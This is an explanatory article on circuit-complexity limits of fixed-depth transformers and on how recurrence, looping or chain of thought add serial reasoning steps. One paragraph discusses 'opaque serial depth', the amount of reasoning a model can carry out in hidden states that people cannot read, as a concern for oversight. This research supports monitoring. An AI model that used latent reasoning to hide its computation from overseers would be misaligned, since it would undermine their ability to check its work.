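# Whether multi-step reasoning needs recurrent computation beyond a fixed-depth transformer

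## Layers, steps and recurrence: what the question is

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. It turns text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers and predicts what comes next. The number of layers is the same for easy and hard questions. Some problems, however, consist of steps that each need the result of the one before. Researchers disagree about whether a network with a fixed number of layers can do such reasoning, and whether a larger network of the same kind would be enough. The alternative is some form of recurrence, which means feeding the result of a computation back into the same computation.

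*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that adding parallel computation is not enough for reasoning, decision making and modelling physical systems, and that progress requires more sequential steps. It also objects that scaling studies usually report a model's size and its computation as one number each, which hides the difference between a wide network and a deep one.

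### The forward pass

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The transformer's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network looks up a vector for each token (a list of numbers, 512 in the original model) and adds a signal for the token's position in the text. Between layers, it keeps one vector per token, called the token's hidden state.

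Each layer updates all the hidden states in two operations. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. For each token, the layer computes a "query" vector and compares it with a "key" vector from every token it can attend to. It converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, then uses them to take a weighted sum of those tokens' "value" vectors. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key. In a language model, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The second operation is a small feed-forward network that transforms each token's vector separately. Each operation adds its output to the existing hidden state, so earlier information can persist. The next layer repeats both operations with its own parameters.

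After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, and it yields one next token.

Within a layer, a transformer can process the thousandth token at the same time as the 999th, because both need only the hidden states from the layer below. A longer text therefore adds work to each layer but does not add layers. Vaswani and colleagues designed the transformer to allow this parallel processing. The recurrent networks it replaced read a text one token at a time and update a state at each, so the number of sequential operations grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas a self-attention layer takes a constant number. Graphics processors can thus train a transformer on all positions of a text at once, and the smaller of the two 2017 models trained in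 only twelve hours on eight of them.

The depth of a network is the number of layers a signal passes through in sequence during one forward pass, counting a repeated layer each time it is used. The depth of a fixed-depth transformer does not grow with the length or difficulty of the input.

### Circuits, serial work and parallel work

A layer is an imprecise unit because it contains many operations, so theorists prefer to measure computation with circuits. A circuit is a diagram of simple operations, called gates, connected by wires that never form a loop. Each gate computes its output after all its inputs have values. A circuit's size is the number of gates it contains. Its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal can pass through, one after another, on its way to the output.

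Proofs about transformers mostly use threshold gates, which count the ones among any number of input bits and compare the count with a fixed number. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, give the example of a gate that outputs 1 if at most three of its inputs are 1. On the input 110011 it outputs 0, because there are four ones. AND, OR and NOT gates are special cases of threshold gates.

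With one processor for every gate, the time a computation takes is proportional to the circuit's depth, however many gates there are. Extra processors shorten the parallel part of a computation but not the serial part, where each step needs the result of the one before. Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle a solver can fill many blanks independently, while in a hard one each blank depends on the others. A pile of easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but adding people speeds up only the pile.

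Their formal definition uses circuits of polynomial size, meaning that the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. A problem is parallel if such circuits can solve it with a depth that grows no faster than some power of the logarithm of that length; otherwise it is "inherently serial". Researchers widely believe, but have not proved, that some problems with efficient algorithms are inherently serial. The label describes the worst case, so a parallel method may still solve most instances that come up in practice, or give an answer that is close enough.

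For real networks the count can be surprisingly high. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, work with gates that take at most two inputs. They start with a toy network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output:

- The first hidden layer multiplies and applies an activation function, for a depth of 2.
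- The second multiplies, adds four numbers in pairs (two steps) and applies the activation function, for a depth of 4.
- The output multiplies and adds four numbers, for a depth of 3.

The total is 9. By the same method, the depth of Google's Gemma 3 models is at most 4,490 for the smallest one measured and 11,662 for the largest, at the longest input each accepts. A better circuit for the same function might be shallower. The depth grows slightly with the length of the text, because adding up T numbers in pairs takes log₂ T steps. For the largest model the formula is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, so doubling the length adds 20. With threshold gates, which take any number of inputs, the depth does not grow with length.

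### A chain of sixteen rules

A small knowledge base shows what happens when there are too few steps. It starts with one fact, A0, and sixteen rules: "A0 implies A1", "A1 implies A2" and so on up to "A15 implies A16". Forward chaining derives new facts in rounds. In each round, every rule whose premise was known at the start of the round adds its conclusion to the known facts. The rounds continue until one adds nothing new.

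| Round | Rule that adds a fact | Known set afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | A0 |
| 1 | A0 implies A1 | A0, A1 |
| 2 | A1 implies A2 | A0 to A2 |
| 8 | A7 implies A8 | A0 to A8 |
| 9 | A8 implies A9 | A0 to A9 |
| 16 | A15 implies A16 | A0 to A16 |
| 17 | None | Unchanged, so the process stops |

Sixteen rounds are necessary because each round adds exactly one fact. Suppose the known set after round k runs from A0 to Ak. In the next round, the earlier rules only repeat known conclusions, the rule "Ak implies Ak+1" adds one fact, and every later rule still lacks its premise. *Dynamical Packaging Systems* (2026) gives the general bound that rules of this kind settle after at most as many rounds that add facts as there are possible facts, because each such round adds at least one.

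A network that can perform only eight of these rounds ends with A0 to A8 and misses A9 to A16, half of the sixteen conclusions. It correctly answers that A5 holds but wrongly answers that A12 does not follow. Extra width would not help, because every round already checks all sixteen rules, and the rule that derives A9 cannot apply until A8 has been derived. If all sixteen rules instead started from A0 ("A0 implies B1" to "A0 implies B16"), one round would derive all sixteen conclusions.

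Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, implemented this procedure in BERT, a transformer language model with twelve layers in its base version, by setting the weights by hand instead of training them. The first layer sorts the text into facts and rules. Each later layer performs one round and adds what it has proved to the known facts, and the last also checks whether the query is among them. They prove that with n layers this design solves every problem in their test family that takes up to n − 2 steps, and their twelve-layer version solved problems of up to ten steps without error. With this design, the chain of sixteen rules would need eighteen layers, and twelve layers would get only as far as A10.

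Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, make the same point with the fact A and the rules "A implies B" and "A and B imply C". Only the rule for B can apply in the first layer, because C also requires B, which has not yet been derived. They assume that attention retrieves facts once per layer and that the network works forward from those facts, and they conclude that the network cannot complete a chain with more steps than it has layers. This conclusion depends on the assumption, because a network that combines rules with one another can complete a simple chain in far fewer layers.

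### Ways to supply more steps

The simplest remedy is to add layers. Eight more would let the eight-round network reach A16, but a chain of seventeen rules would again be too long for it. Each new layer also has its own weights to train and store.

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, applies the same block of layers several times within one forward pass. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages: the network computes a first hidden state h₀ = P(x) from the input x, updates it R times by hᵣ₊₁ = F(hᵣ) with the same weights in F each time, and computes the answer from the last state, G(h_R). If the block has L layers, the total depth is R × L. An eight-layer block that runs twice would reach A16 without extra weights, and a third run would extend the chain further. The hand-built BERT suits this arrangement well because all its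 layers after the first have identical weights. Trained models can show a similar pattern. On puzzles about chains of liars, *SanSi* (2026) reports a model that handles 3 dependent steps after one loop, 6 after two and 11 after four.

A network can also be recurrent along the text, carrying a state from token to token. The longest run of dependent steps then grows with the number of tokens as well as the number of layers. How much this helps may depend on the order of the input. A network that reads the sixteen rules once, updating its list of facts after each, reaches A16 if the rules are in order but only A1 if they are in reverse. Not every carried state adds serial steps. Liu and colleagues class state-space models such as Mamba with the parallel designs, because hardware can compute their simple updates for all tokens together.

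The two kinds of recurrence differ in the training time and memory they need. *Turbo Connection* (2026) compares repeated layers with a design that passes information from the upper layers at one token to the lower layers at later tokens. Repeating layers to multiply the depth by D also multiplies training time and memory by D. The token-to-token design leaves memory almost unchanged and lengthens training by a factor much smaller than D, but it loses some of the parallel processing that made transformers efficient to train.

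None of this is necessary if the model can write down its intermediate steps. In a standard transformer, "each token receives exactly L block applications" (*Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models*, 2026), and further iteration requires extra tokens or a changed architecture. Chain of thought uses extra tokens to provide what *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls "serial steps on demand". The model writes intermediate reasoning and reads it back before it answers. The eight-round network could write down that A8 holds, start its next forward pass from there and finish at A16.

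Whether reasoning needs recurrence depends on what counts as the system. Liu and colleagues distinguish the architecture from the procedure for running it. A single pass of a fixed-depth transformer contains no recurrence, but when the same transformer writes text and rereads it, the process is recurrent, with the text as its state.

A last option is to feed back hidden vectors instead of words, using the final hidden state of one pass directly as the input to the next. This is one form of latent reasoning, the term for intermediate reasoning that stays in hidden states. The number of dependent steps grows with the number of passes, as in chain of thought, but there is no text to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind measure this loss with what they call opaque serial depth, the longest run of dependent computation a model can do without passing through a step that people can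 read. If written tokens count as readable, the count restarts at each one. Loops, carried states and fed-back vectors all increase this depth, so the researchers suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent architectures.

### Where the idea came from

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, treated the number of layer-to-layer transformations as a network's computation time and asked why a person should have to fix it in advance. An older design, the self-delimiting network, already had a neuron that ended the computation when it crossed a threshold. Graves made the decision trainable with a "halting unit", which produces a number between 0 and 1 after each step. The network moves on once these numbers add up to 0.99 or more. Training penalizes every step because, without a penalty, a network tends to go on for as long as it can.

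In one test, networks had to determine whether a vector of 64 numbers contained an odd or even number of ones. A network limited to a single step was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the halting unit and a low enough penalty, the average error fell below 5%. On ordinary text, where the task was to predict the next character, the method did not produce a large gain, and results were sensitive to the size of the penalty.

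Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*, brought the idea to transformers. Their network applies one layer repeatedly to all positions in parallel, and in one version a halting unit determines when to stop at each position. They trained it to copy, reverse and add strings of 40 digits and tested it on strings of 400. It got 96% of characters right when reversing, against 13% for a standard transformer, but only 34% when adding, against 7%. On questions about short stories, the version with halting took an average of 2.3 steps per position when the answer depended on one fact, 3.1 when it depended on two and 3.8 when it depended on three. In machine translation, however, halting made results slightly worse.

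They also stated a limit that is still central to the debate. The total number of operations in a standard transformer grows with the input, but the number of sequential operations depends only on the number of layers. If a task requires processing the elements one at a time, a network of any fixed depth T will get some input longer than T wrong. They offered this as an intuition, without a proof. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, gave what he describes as the first explicit formalization.

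### Represent, learn, pay

The debate involves three questions, and answering one does not settle the others. The first, expressivity, is whether the network could represent the computation given the best possible weights. The second, learnability, is whether ordinary training finds such weights. The third is whether the extra serial computation is a better use of resources than the alternatives.

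| Evidence | What it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs | What a network can represent, usually as inputs grow without limit | Whether training gets there, and what happens at ordinary lengths |
| Small networks on artificial tasks | Whether training finds a method when the number of steps is known | Whether the result carries over to large models and natural language |
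| Language models trained with loops | Whether looping works at scale, and on which tasks | What the same effort would have achieved with another design |
| Comparisons at equal cost | Whether extra steps pay, for the resource held equal | The result when a different resource is scarce |
| Deployed systems | What models in use can do | Which feature of the design or training is responsible |

Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their proofs hold for "large enough" inputs, so a transformer may still solve the same problems when the input is small. A model with eighty layers could, in principle, follow a chain of sixteen rules.

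Zhang and colleagues show that a model can fail to learn a procedure it is able to represent. They built a BERT that solves their logic problems perfectly, then trained an ordinary one on hundreds of thousands of examples. The trained model scored 95.5% on six-step problems from the generator used for its training data. On six-step problems from a second generator, with the same rules of logic, it scored 57.3%, not far above guessing. It had learned statistical regularities instead of the procedure, such as that a query is more likely to be provable when a problem contains many rules.

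More depth than the minimum can help training. Vompa and Tammet trained transformers on problems of up to six steps, for which eight layers should be more than enough if each layer handles one step. But even with training methods designed to discourage shortcuts, models that answered directly caught up with those that wrote out their reasoning only as the number of layers increased from 8 towards 128. Models that wrote out their reasoning still did better on problems with more steps than any in the training data.

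Whether a looped network outperforms an ordinary one can depend on the measure. Le and colleagues cite an experiment by Saunshi and others that compared a twelve-layer block run twice with an ordinary network of 24 separate layers. Both trained on 250 billion tokens and performed 24 layer applications per pass. The looped network scored higher on mathematical word problems, 34.3 against 29.3, with about half as many layer weights to store. But it was worse at predicting text, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error where lower is better) of 7.90 against 7.40.

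## Proofs of what a fixed number of layers cannot compute

Hahn gave the first proof for a simplified transformer with hard attention, meaning each attention head reads only the position with the highest score. Real models use soft attention, a weighted average over all positions, but Hahn cites studies of trained models in which most of the weight falls on one or a few positions.

His main test problem is PARITY, the task from Graves's experiment of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s. A two-state machine can solve it by reading the string once and switching state at each 1. PARITY is hard for attention because flipping any single bit reverses the answer, so a network must take every bit into account.

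For any hard-attention transformer, Hahn shows how to find a string that it gets wrong. The first step is to fix a small share of the bits to values that get high attention scores from many heads in the first layer. Those heads then attend to the fixed bits, whatever the rest of the string contains, so each vector in the first layer depends on only a few of the bits that are still free. Hahn repeats this step for each later layer. At the end, 90% of the bits (or any other share below 100%) can still be free, but the output depends on at most c of them, and c does not grow with the length of the string. In a long enough string, some free bit therefore has no effect on the output. Flipping that bit changes the correct answer but not the transformer's answer, so the transformer is wrong on one of the two strings.

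The same method shows that hard attention cannot check whether brackets match. The method does not apply to problems where a few symbols can determine the answer. For instance, a single head can check that a string consists only of ones by searching for a zero.

Hahn needed further assumptions for soft attention, and without them a transformer can recognize PARITY. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2024) describes a soft-attention transformer, built by David Chiang and Peter Cholak, that does so at every length. Averaging over all positions lets a transformer count, which it cannot do with the kind of hard attention Hahn studied. A proof of what real transformers cannot compute therefore has to allow for counting.

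### From layers to threshold circuits

TC0 is the class of problems that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve. AC0 is defined the same way, except that its circuits use only AND, OR and NOT gates. PARITY is in TC0, as a circuit for five bits illustrates, but mathematicians proved in the 1980s that it is not in AC0.

The circuit starts with five threshold gates, which test whether the string has at least one, two, three, four and five ones. It inverts the outputs of the second and fourth gates, and a last gate outputs 1 if at least three of the five values are now 1. If the string has three ones, the first gates output 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, which becomes 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 after inversion. The last gate then outputs 1, which is correct for an odd number of ones. If the string has four ones, the values after inversion are 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, and the last gate outputs 0. A string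 of a thousand bits needs a thousand gates at the start but no additional levels. PARITY therefore does not need serial computation, although it looks like a serial problem when one reads the bits in order.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that fixed-depth transformers with soft attention can solve only problems in TC0. They assumed that the network stores each number in a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the number of tokens. For a text of a million tokens, that is a fixed multiple of about 20 bits. Strobl and colleagues explain why theorists often choose this amount. If the number of bits is fixed, a head cannot spread its attention evenly over a very long text, because every weight rounds down to zero, while unlimited bits would let a single number hold an arbitrary amount of information.

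The proof replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit:

- Many operations involve only one or two tokens, such as computing a query, comparing it with a key or applying the feed-forward network. Their inputs are a few numbers of about log n bits each. Twenty bits have about a million possible values, and in general the number of combinations is some power of n. A circuit can therefore store the whole operation as a table. One AND gate recognizes each row and OR gates collect the results, so the depth is constant and the size polynomial.
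- The circuit needs a score for every pair of tokens. It uses n² copies of the comparison side by side, which adds gates but no depth.
- Attention then adds up n numbers, once for the total of the weights and once for the weighted sum of the values. AND, OR and NOT gates cannot do this in constant depth, but threshold gates can, because they count.
- Dividing one sum by the other again involves only a few short numbers.

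If the circuit for one layer has depth D, the circuit for L layers has depth L × D, and neither factor depends on the length of the text. If D is 20, a hundred layers give a depth of 2,000 whether the text has ten tokens or ten million. The tables would be too large to be practical for a real model, and a practical circuit would use multiplication instead, but the proof requires only that the circuit's size be polynomial in the length of the text.

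Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe this simulation as the basis of most results on transformers that answer without a chain of thought. David Chiang later showed that the details of the arithmetic matter less than they first seemed to, because transformers stay within TC0 even if the number of bits grows as fast as a power of n. Kolaitis and Sengupta also report that transformers with about log n bits can solve every problem in TC0 if their hidden states may widen as a power of n, so the bound is tight in that case.

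### Three problems that seem to need more depth

How much this bound matters depends on which problems lie outside TC0. Complexity theorists compare TC0 with several larger classes, each containing all the classes above it in the table.

| Class | What its problems require | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | Threshold circuits of constant depth | PARITY, sorting, multiplication |
| NC1 | Circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows in proportion to log n | Composing permutations of five objects |
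| L | Memory of about log n bits, enough to hold a few positions in the input | Connections in a graph with two-way links |
| NL | The same memory, plus the ability to guess correctly | Connections in a graph with one-way links |
| P | Time that grows no faster than a power of n | Inference with rules that have several premises |

Each example for the four larger classes is complete for its class, meaning that it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it by a simple procedure. So if constant-depth threshold circuits could compose permutations of five objects, they could solve every problem in NC1.

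Composing permutations amounts to following five cups through a series of shuffles and reporting where each one ends up. An observer has to remember only which of 120 arrangements the cups are in. The problem belongs to NC1 because one can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes ten rounds for 1,024 shuffles, and the number of rounds grows slowly with the input. With two cups the problem is PARITY, because only the number of swaps matters. Order begins to matter with three cups, but the task breaks down into a fixed number of counting tasks until there are five. Strobl and colleagues compare the problem to interpreting a phrase such as "the child of the enemy of Ann", where each relation roughly acts as a permutation of the people it could refer to.

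The example problem for NL is to decide whether a path of one-way links leads from one point of a graph to another. A machine that could always guess the right link would need to remember only its current point and the number of steps taken.

This method fails for rules with several premises, such as "A and B imply C". To prove C, the machine has to prove both A and B, keeping track of one task while it works on the other, and each may depend on two further facts. The list of unfinished tasks can outgrow a memory of log n bits. Logicians call such rules Horn clauses, and *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) lists reasoning with them among the P-complete problems.

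The sixteen-rule chain belongs to an easier family of problems. Each rule has one premise, so A12 follows from A0 exactly when a path of rules leads from one to the other. Deciding this for arbitrary sets of such rules is NL-complete. If each fact leads to at most one other, as in the chain, an algorithm can follow the path without guessing, so the problem is in L. The chain's numbering makes it easier still. If the only possible rules are of the form "Ai implies Ai+1", then A12 follows exactly when the first twelve rules are all present, which a single AND gate can check. The problem therefore doesn't require the twelve rounds that forward chaining takes to reach A12.

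### What the limit assumes

Nobody has proved that any of the three problems lies outside TC0. AC0 is smaller than TC0, but as far as anyone knows, TC0 could equal P, in which case every class between them would also equal P.

The limit is most secure for general rule-based inference and least secure for state tracking, because the proofs rest on assumptions of different strength. Fixed-depth transformers cannot track the cups if TC0 differs from NC1. In that case they cannot solve the other two problems either, because the classes of those problems contain NC1. For rules with several premises, it is enough to assume that TC0 differs from P, which is a weaker assumption and could hold even if TC0 equals NC1.

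Most theorists believe these assumptions, but the known lower bounds are very weak. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026), in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, proved that some function needs about n^2.5 gates in a circuit with two levels of threshold gates. The previous record, about n², had stood for a decade. Their function comes from the class of problems solvable in exponential time with an oracle for hard search problems, which is thought to be much larger than P. A proof that a function lies outside TC0 would have to rule out circuits of every polynomial size at every constant depth.

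*TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of open problems checked on 10 August 2026, describes how close another approach comes to separating TC0 from NC1. A threshold circuit of depth d for PARITY needs at least n^(1 + c^−d) wires, with c about 2.41. Proving a bound of the same form for an NC1-complete problem, for every c above 1, would separate the two classes. At depth 10 the present bound is about n^1.00015, which for a million input bits is 0.2% more than one wire per bit, ignoring constant factors. A known obstacle is that TC0 circuits can probably compute functions that look random to any efficient test, which would rule out the most common style of lower-bound proof.

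### The status of the assumption in December 2026

AI systems settled many questions in complexity theory in the second half of 2026, so a problem that was open in August may since have been solved. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science as of 7 October. One group shows that a machine with logarithmic memory (the class L) cannot compute more by making random choices. Judging by the titles, none of the results separates TC0 from NC1.

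The most relevant later result is Anthropic's computer-checked proof, from November, that VP ≠ VNP. VP and VNP are classes of polynomials rather than yes-or-no problems, and algebraic circuits compute these polynomials by adding and multiplying. To calculate the permanent of a square table, take every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, multiply the chosen entries together, and add up the products. The proof shows that algebraic circuits for the permanent must grow faster than any power of the table's size.

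Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) why this does not carry over to ordinary circuits, which are built from AND, OR and NOT gates. The corresponding statement would be that ordinary circuits of polynomial size and depth about (log n)² cannot compute the permanent and similar counting functions. But algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones. A fast randomized method can determine whether an algebraic circuit computes anything other than zero, whereas the same question is NP-complete for ordinary circuits with only two levels. A proof can rely on the weakness of algebraic circuits and therefore not apply to ordinary ones. Even a proof for ordinary circuits would not settle whether threshold circuits can follow five cups, because it would concern the permanent.

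Experts disagree about how soon such questions will be settled. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) was surprised by an OpenAI proof that matrix multiplication needs more than about n² operations, because he had not expected this lower bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. He now thinks that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Fortnow replies in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026) that there are still no good approaches. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not settle the matter for transformers, because it would leave open whether TC0 equals P.

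The separation of TC0 from NC1 therefore appears to be still unproved, and even widely believed assumptions can turn out to be false. The 1999 exponential-time hypothesis, on which many other hardness results depended, held that deciding whether certain logical formulas can be satisfied takes time 2^(cn) for some c above 0. In October 2026 OpenAI published a faster algorithm, and Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) judged it safe to assume that the hypothesis is false. The algorithm has no direct bearing on TC0, but it is a reason to present the limits on state tracking and connectivity as conditional.

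### Limits that need no assumption

Hahn's limit for hard attention holds regardless of these open questions, and so does one that follows from number formats. Real models store each number in a fixed number of bits, and Kolaitis and Sengupta report that fixed-depth transformers of this kind can solve only problems in AC0. Such transformers must therefore fail on PARITY at some input length. This failure comes from rounding, and storing numbers in more bits would remove it without extra layers, so it is weak evidence that reasoning needs more steps.

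The permanent also sets a limit for transformers that use longer numbers. Strobl and colleagues note that it lies outside TC0, as long as a simple procedure can generate the circuit for each input length. This condition, called uniformity, suits a transformer that uses the same weights at every length. Computational Complexity's *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025) points out that if the circuits for different lengths may be unrelated, nobody can rule out constant-depth threshold circuits even for NEXP, a class of problems with exponential running time that is believed to be vastly larger than P.

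In 2024 Binghui Peng, Srini Narayanan and Christos Papadimitriou proved a more direct result about chained lookups, a limit on how well one attention layer can compose two functions. Suppose a text lists the city where each of n people lives and then the mayor of each of n cities, with one token per entry, and the model must name the mayor of Ann's city. In a single layer, the tokens in the list of mayors have no information about where Ann lives. What the final token receives from that list must therefore be enough to answer the question for any city.

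Each attention head sends d + 1 numbers over that connection: the d entries of a weighted sum and the total weight. With H heads and p bits per number, the connection's capacity is H(d + 1)p bits. Telling apart the nⁿ possible lists of mayors takes n log₂ n bits. If the capacity is smaller, two different lists must produce the same bits. These lists name different mayors for at least one city, and if Ann lives there, the network gives the same answer for both lists and is wrong for at least one.

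A layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number can deliver 66,048 bits. By this count, it must fail on some list once there are more than about 5,300 cities. Adding a second layer solves the problem without extra width, because the first layer can retrieve Ann's city at the final token and the second can then retrieve that city's mayor.

Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu extended the result to more layers in *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-layer Transformer*, also from 2024. Their task is to apply L functions in sequence, and their network is a decoder, in which tokens cannot attend to later ones. They proved, without relying on any conjecture about TC0, that a decoder with L layers can do the task only if its width (heads × numbers per head × bits per number) is at least n^c, where c is a positive constant that shrinks as L grows. A decoder with one more layer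 can do the task with exponentially smaller width.

The result depends on the order in which a decoder processes the text. If every token can attend to every other, as in BERT, far fewer layers can do the same task. Proving a similar limit for networks like BERT would be much harder. As Kolaitis and Sengupta explain, it would also yield new lower bounds for a family of constant-depth circuits, which would itself be a breakthrough.

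### Why extra width does not replace depth

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a fixed-depth transformer stays in TC0 even if its width, the length of its hidden states, grows as any power of the input length n. The same holds for padding, which adds blank tokens to give the network more room to compute. The proof requires only that a procedure with logarithmic memory can produce the weights for each input length. Without such a condition, the weights for each length could contain precomputed answers.

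A wider layer has more numbers to multiply and longer sums to add, but the multiplications happen in parallel, and threshold gates add the longer sums in constant depth. If the width is n³, the circuit's size grows by a factor of some power of n, so it stays polynomial, and its depth still doesn't depend on n.

A fixed-depth transformer would need a width that grows faster than every power of the input length n to compute functions outside TC0. The function n^(log₂ n) grows this fast, and for an input of 1,024 tokens it is about 10³⁰. An extreme case is a network that stores the answer to every possible input, which for twenty shuffles of five cups means 120²⁰, or about 4 × 10⁴¹, answers. A transformer can get past the TC0 limit with far less computation if its number of layers grows slowly with the input length, or if it writes out a long enough chain of reasoning.

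Increasing a model's parameters tenfold without adding layers leaves it with the same limit on these problems, assuming that TC0 differs from the larger classes. Merrill and Sabharwal add that width may matter more than depth for other problems, such as those that require a lot of knowledge or divide easily into parallel parts.

### A hundred layers and twenty steps

Real inputs are finite, and for any fixed maximum length, some constant-depth circuit solves the problem, if only by storing all the answers. If TC0 differs from NC1, then every hundred-layer transformer fails to track five cups through some long enough series of shuffles, but the theorem doesn't establish whether that length is thirty shuffles or thirty billion.

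Explicit designs give a better idea of how many layers a problem needs. For each design, the table shows the number of layers needed for a problem of about twenty steps and the largest problem it could solve with a hundred layers. The first row extends the hand-built BERT of Zhang and colleagues, and the other two use formulas from Merrill and Sabharwal.

| Problem | Layers needed | For about 20 steps | Largest problem for 100 layers |
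|---|---|---|---|
| Forward chaining, one round per layer | k + 2 for k rounds | 22 | 98 rounds |
| Composing n shuffles of five objects | 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 | 25 | About 8.4 million shuffles |
| Finding a path among n points | 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 | 28 (21 points) | About 2.2 trillion points |

A hundred layers are therefore enough for twenty steps of any of the three kinds. Forward chaining also works for rules with several premises.

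The last figure in the table holds only in theory, because in practice the length of the input limits the design for graphs, not the number of layers. For a graph of n points, the design needs n² tokens for the links and another n³ blank tokens. A context window of 256,000 tokens, which Kolaitis and Sengupta give as an example for current models, fits a graph of at most 63 points.

The theorems become relevant when a problem has many more steps than the model has layers and no shortcut is known, as in a derivation of a thousand rounds using rules with several premises. A hundred-layer network that performs one round per layer would stop a tenth of the way through. If TC0 differs from P, no choice of weights lets the network solve all such problems as they grow. This does not prove that a hundred layers are too few for a derivation of exactly a thousand rounds. The bound of Chen, Peng and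 Wu does not prove it either, because its exponent is so small for a hundred layers that any real model is wide enough to satisfy it.

Strobl and colleagues defend the study of unlimited input lengths partly because the longest input a model accepts keeps growing, and had reached 128,000 tokens with GPT-4 Turbo. The number of layers has grown much more slowly. In the comments on Computational Complexity's post about nonuniform circuits, one reader objected that constant depth is the wrong model because each new frontier model has more layers than the last. The reply was that networks seem to be getting wider and shallower, because such networks are easier to train in parallel, and that "shallow" still means hundreds of layers.

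They also argue that some theoretical limits show up at modest lengths, since in one experiment transformers failed to learn PARITY on strings of 2 to 50 bits. That example fits the argument about depth poorly, because PARITY is in TC0 and Chiang and Cholak built a transformer that recognizes it. The failure must therefore come from training. Likewise, the proofs cannot explain why a hundred-layer model fails on a twenty-step problem, because weights that solve the problem exist.

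## Proofs of what extra steps add

The chain of sixteen rules takes sixteen rounds if each round applies the rules to known facts, but only four if each round joins the rules to one another. The first round combines "A0 implies A1" and "A1 implies A2" into "A0 implies A2", and does the same for every other pair of neighbouring rules. The old rules stay in the set. The second round joins the results, producing rules that span up to four steps. The third reaches eight steps and the fourth sixteen, so the set now contains "A0 implies A12", "A0 implies A16" and every other conclusion. With this method, the network limited to eight rounds could handle a chain of 256 rules.

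The doubling method requires more work per round than forward chaining. Forward chaining checks sixteen rules each round, while the doubling method checks every way of getting from one fact to another through a third. With 17 facts, there are 17³ = 4,913 combinations. A large enough network can check them all at once, so extra size helps here, but only with a method that can use it.

Doubling does not carry over to rules with several premises. Joining "A and B imply C" to "C and D imply E" gives "A, B and D imply E", which has more premises than either original rule. Rules with one premise always fit in the available space, because 17 facts allow only 17 × 17 = 289 of them. But 17 facts form 131,072 sets of premises, which makes about 2.2 million possible rules, and each further fact more than doubles that number. No circuit of polynomial size can hold all these rules as the number of facts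 grows.

This argument rules out only one method, but there is also a general reason to doubt that another exists. Inference with several premises is P-complete, so a fast parallel method for it would yield one for every problem in P, and no problem with an efficient algorithm would be inherently serial. That would mean NC = P, where NC is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with a depth that grows as a power of log n. Few theorists expect this to be true. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that unless NC = P, even transformers whose depth grows as a power of log n cannot solve all problems of this kind. More layers still help. For example, a transformer can use one layer for each round of forward chaining, but the number of layers then has to grow with the number of rounds.

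### Depth that grows with the logarithm

Where doubling works, a chain twice as long needs only one more round. Merrill and Sabharwal turned this into a transformer that finds paths in a graph of n points. The input has one token for each pair of points, n² in all, which records whether a link leads from the first point to the second. After these come n³ padding tokens, one for each combination of a start i, a midpoint k and an end j. Two layers then double the length of the paths that the network has found:

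- In one layer, the padding token for (i, k, j) looks up the pairs (i, k) and (k, j) and records whether both have a path.
- In the next, the token for the pair (i, j) attends equally to its n padding tokens and records whether any of them found a path.

Before the doubling starts, 17 layers identify which points each token represents and record the direct links between points. A final layer outputs the answer.

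For the chain of sixteen rules, this design has 28 layers, ten more than the hand-built BERT would need. It needs fewer layers than the BERT only for chains of 27 or more rules. For a thousand rules, it needs 38 layers, while forward chaining needs 1,002. Unlike ordinary language models, it has some attention heads that attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

Padding tokens let a transformer do more computation in parallel but don't add sequential steps. They are blank regardless of the input, so the network can process them all at once, whereas it has to generate written tokens one at a time. Padding alone therefore leaves a fixed-depth transformer in TC0, but it becomes useful once the depth can grow.

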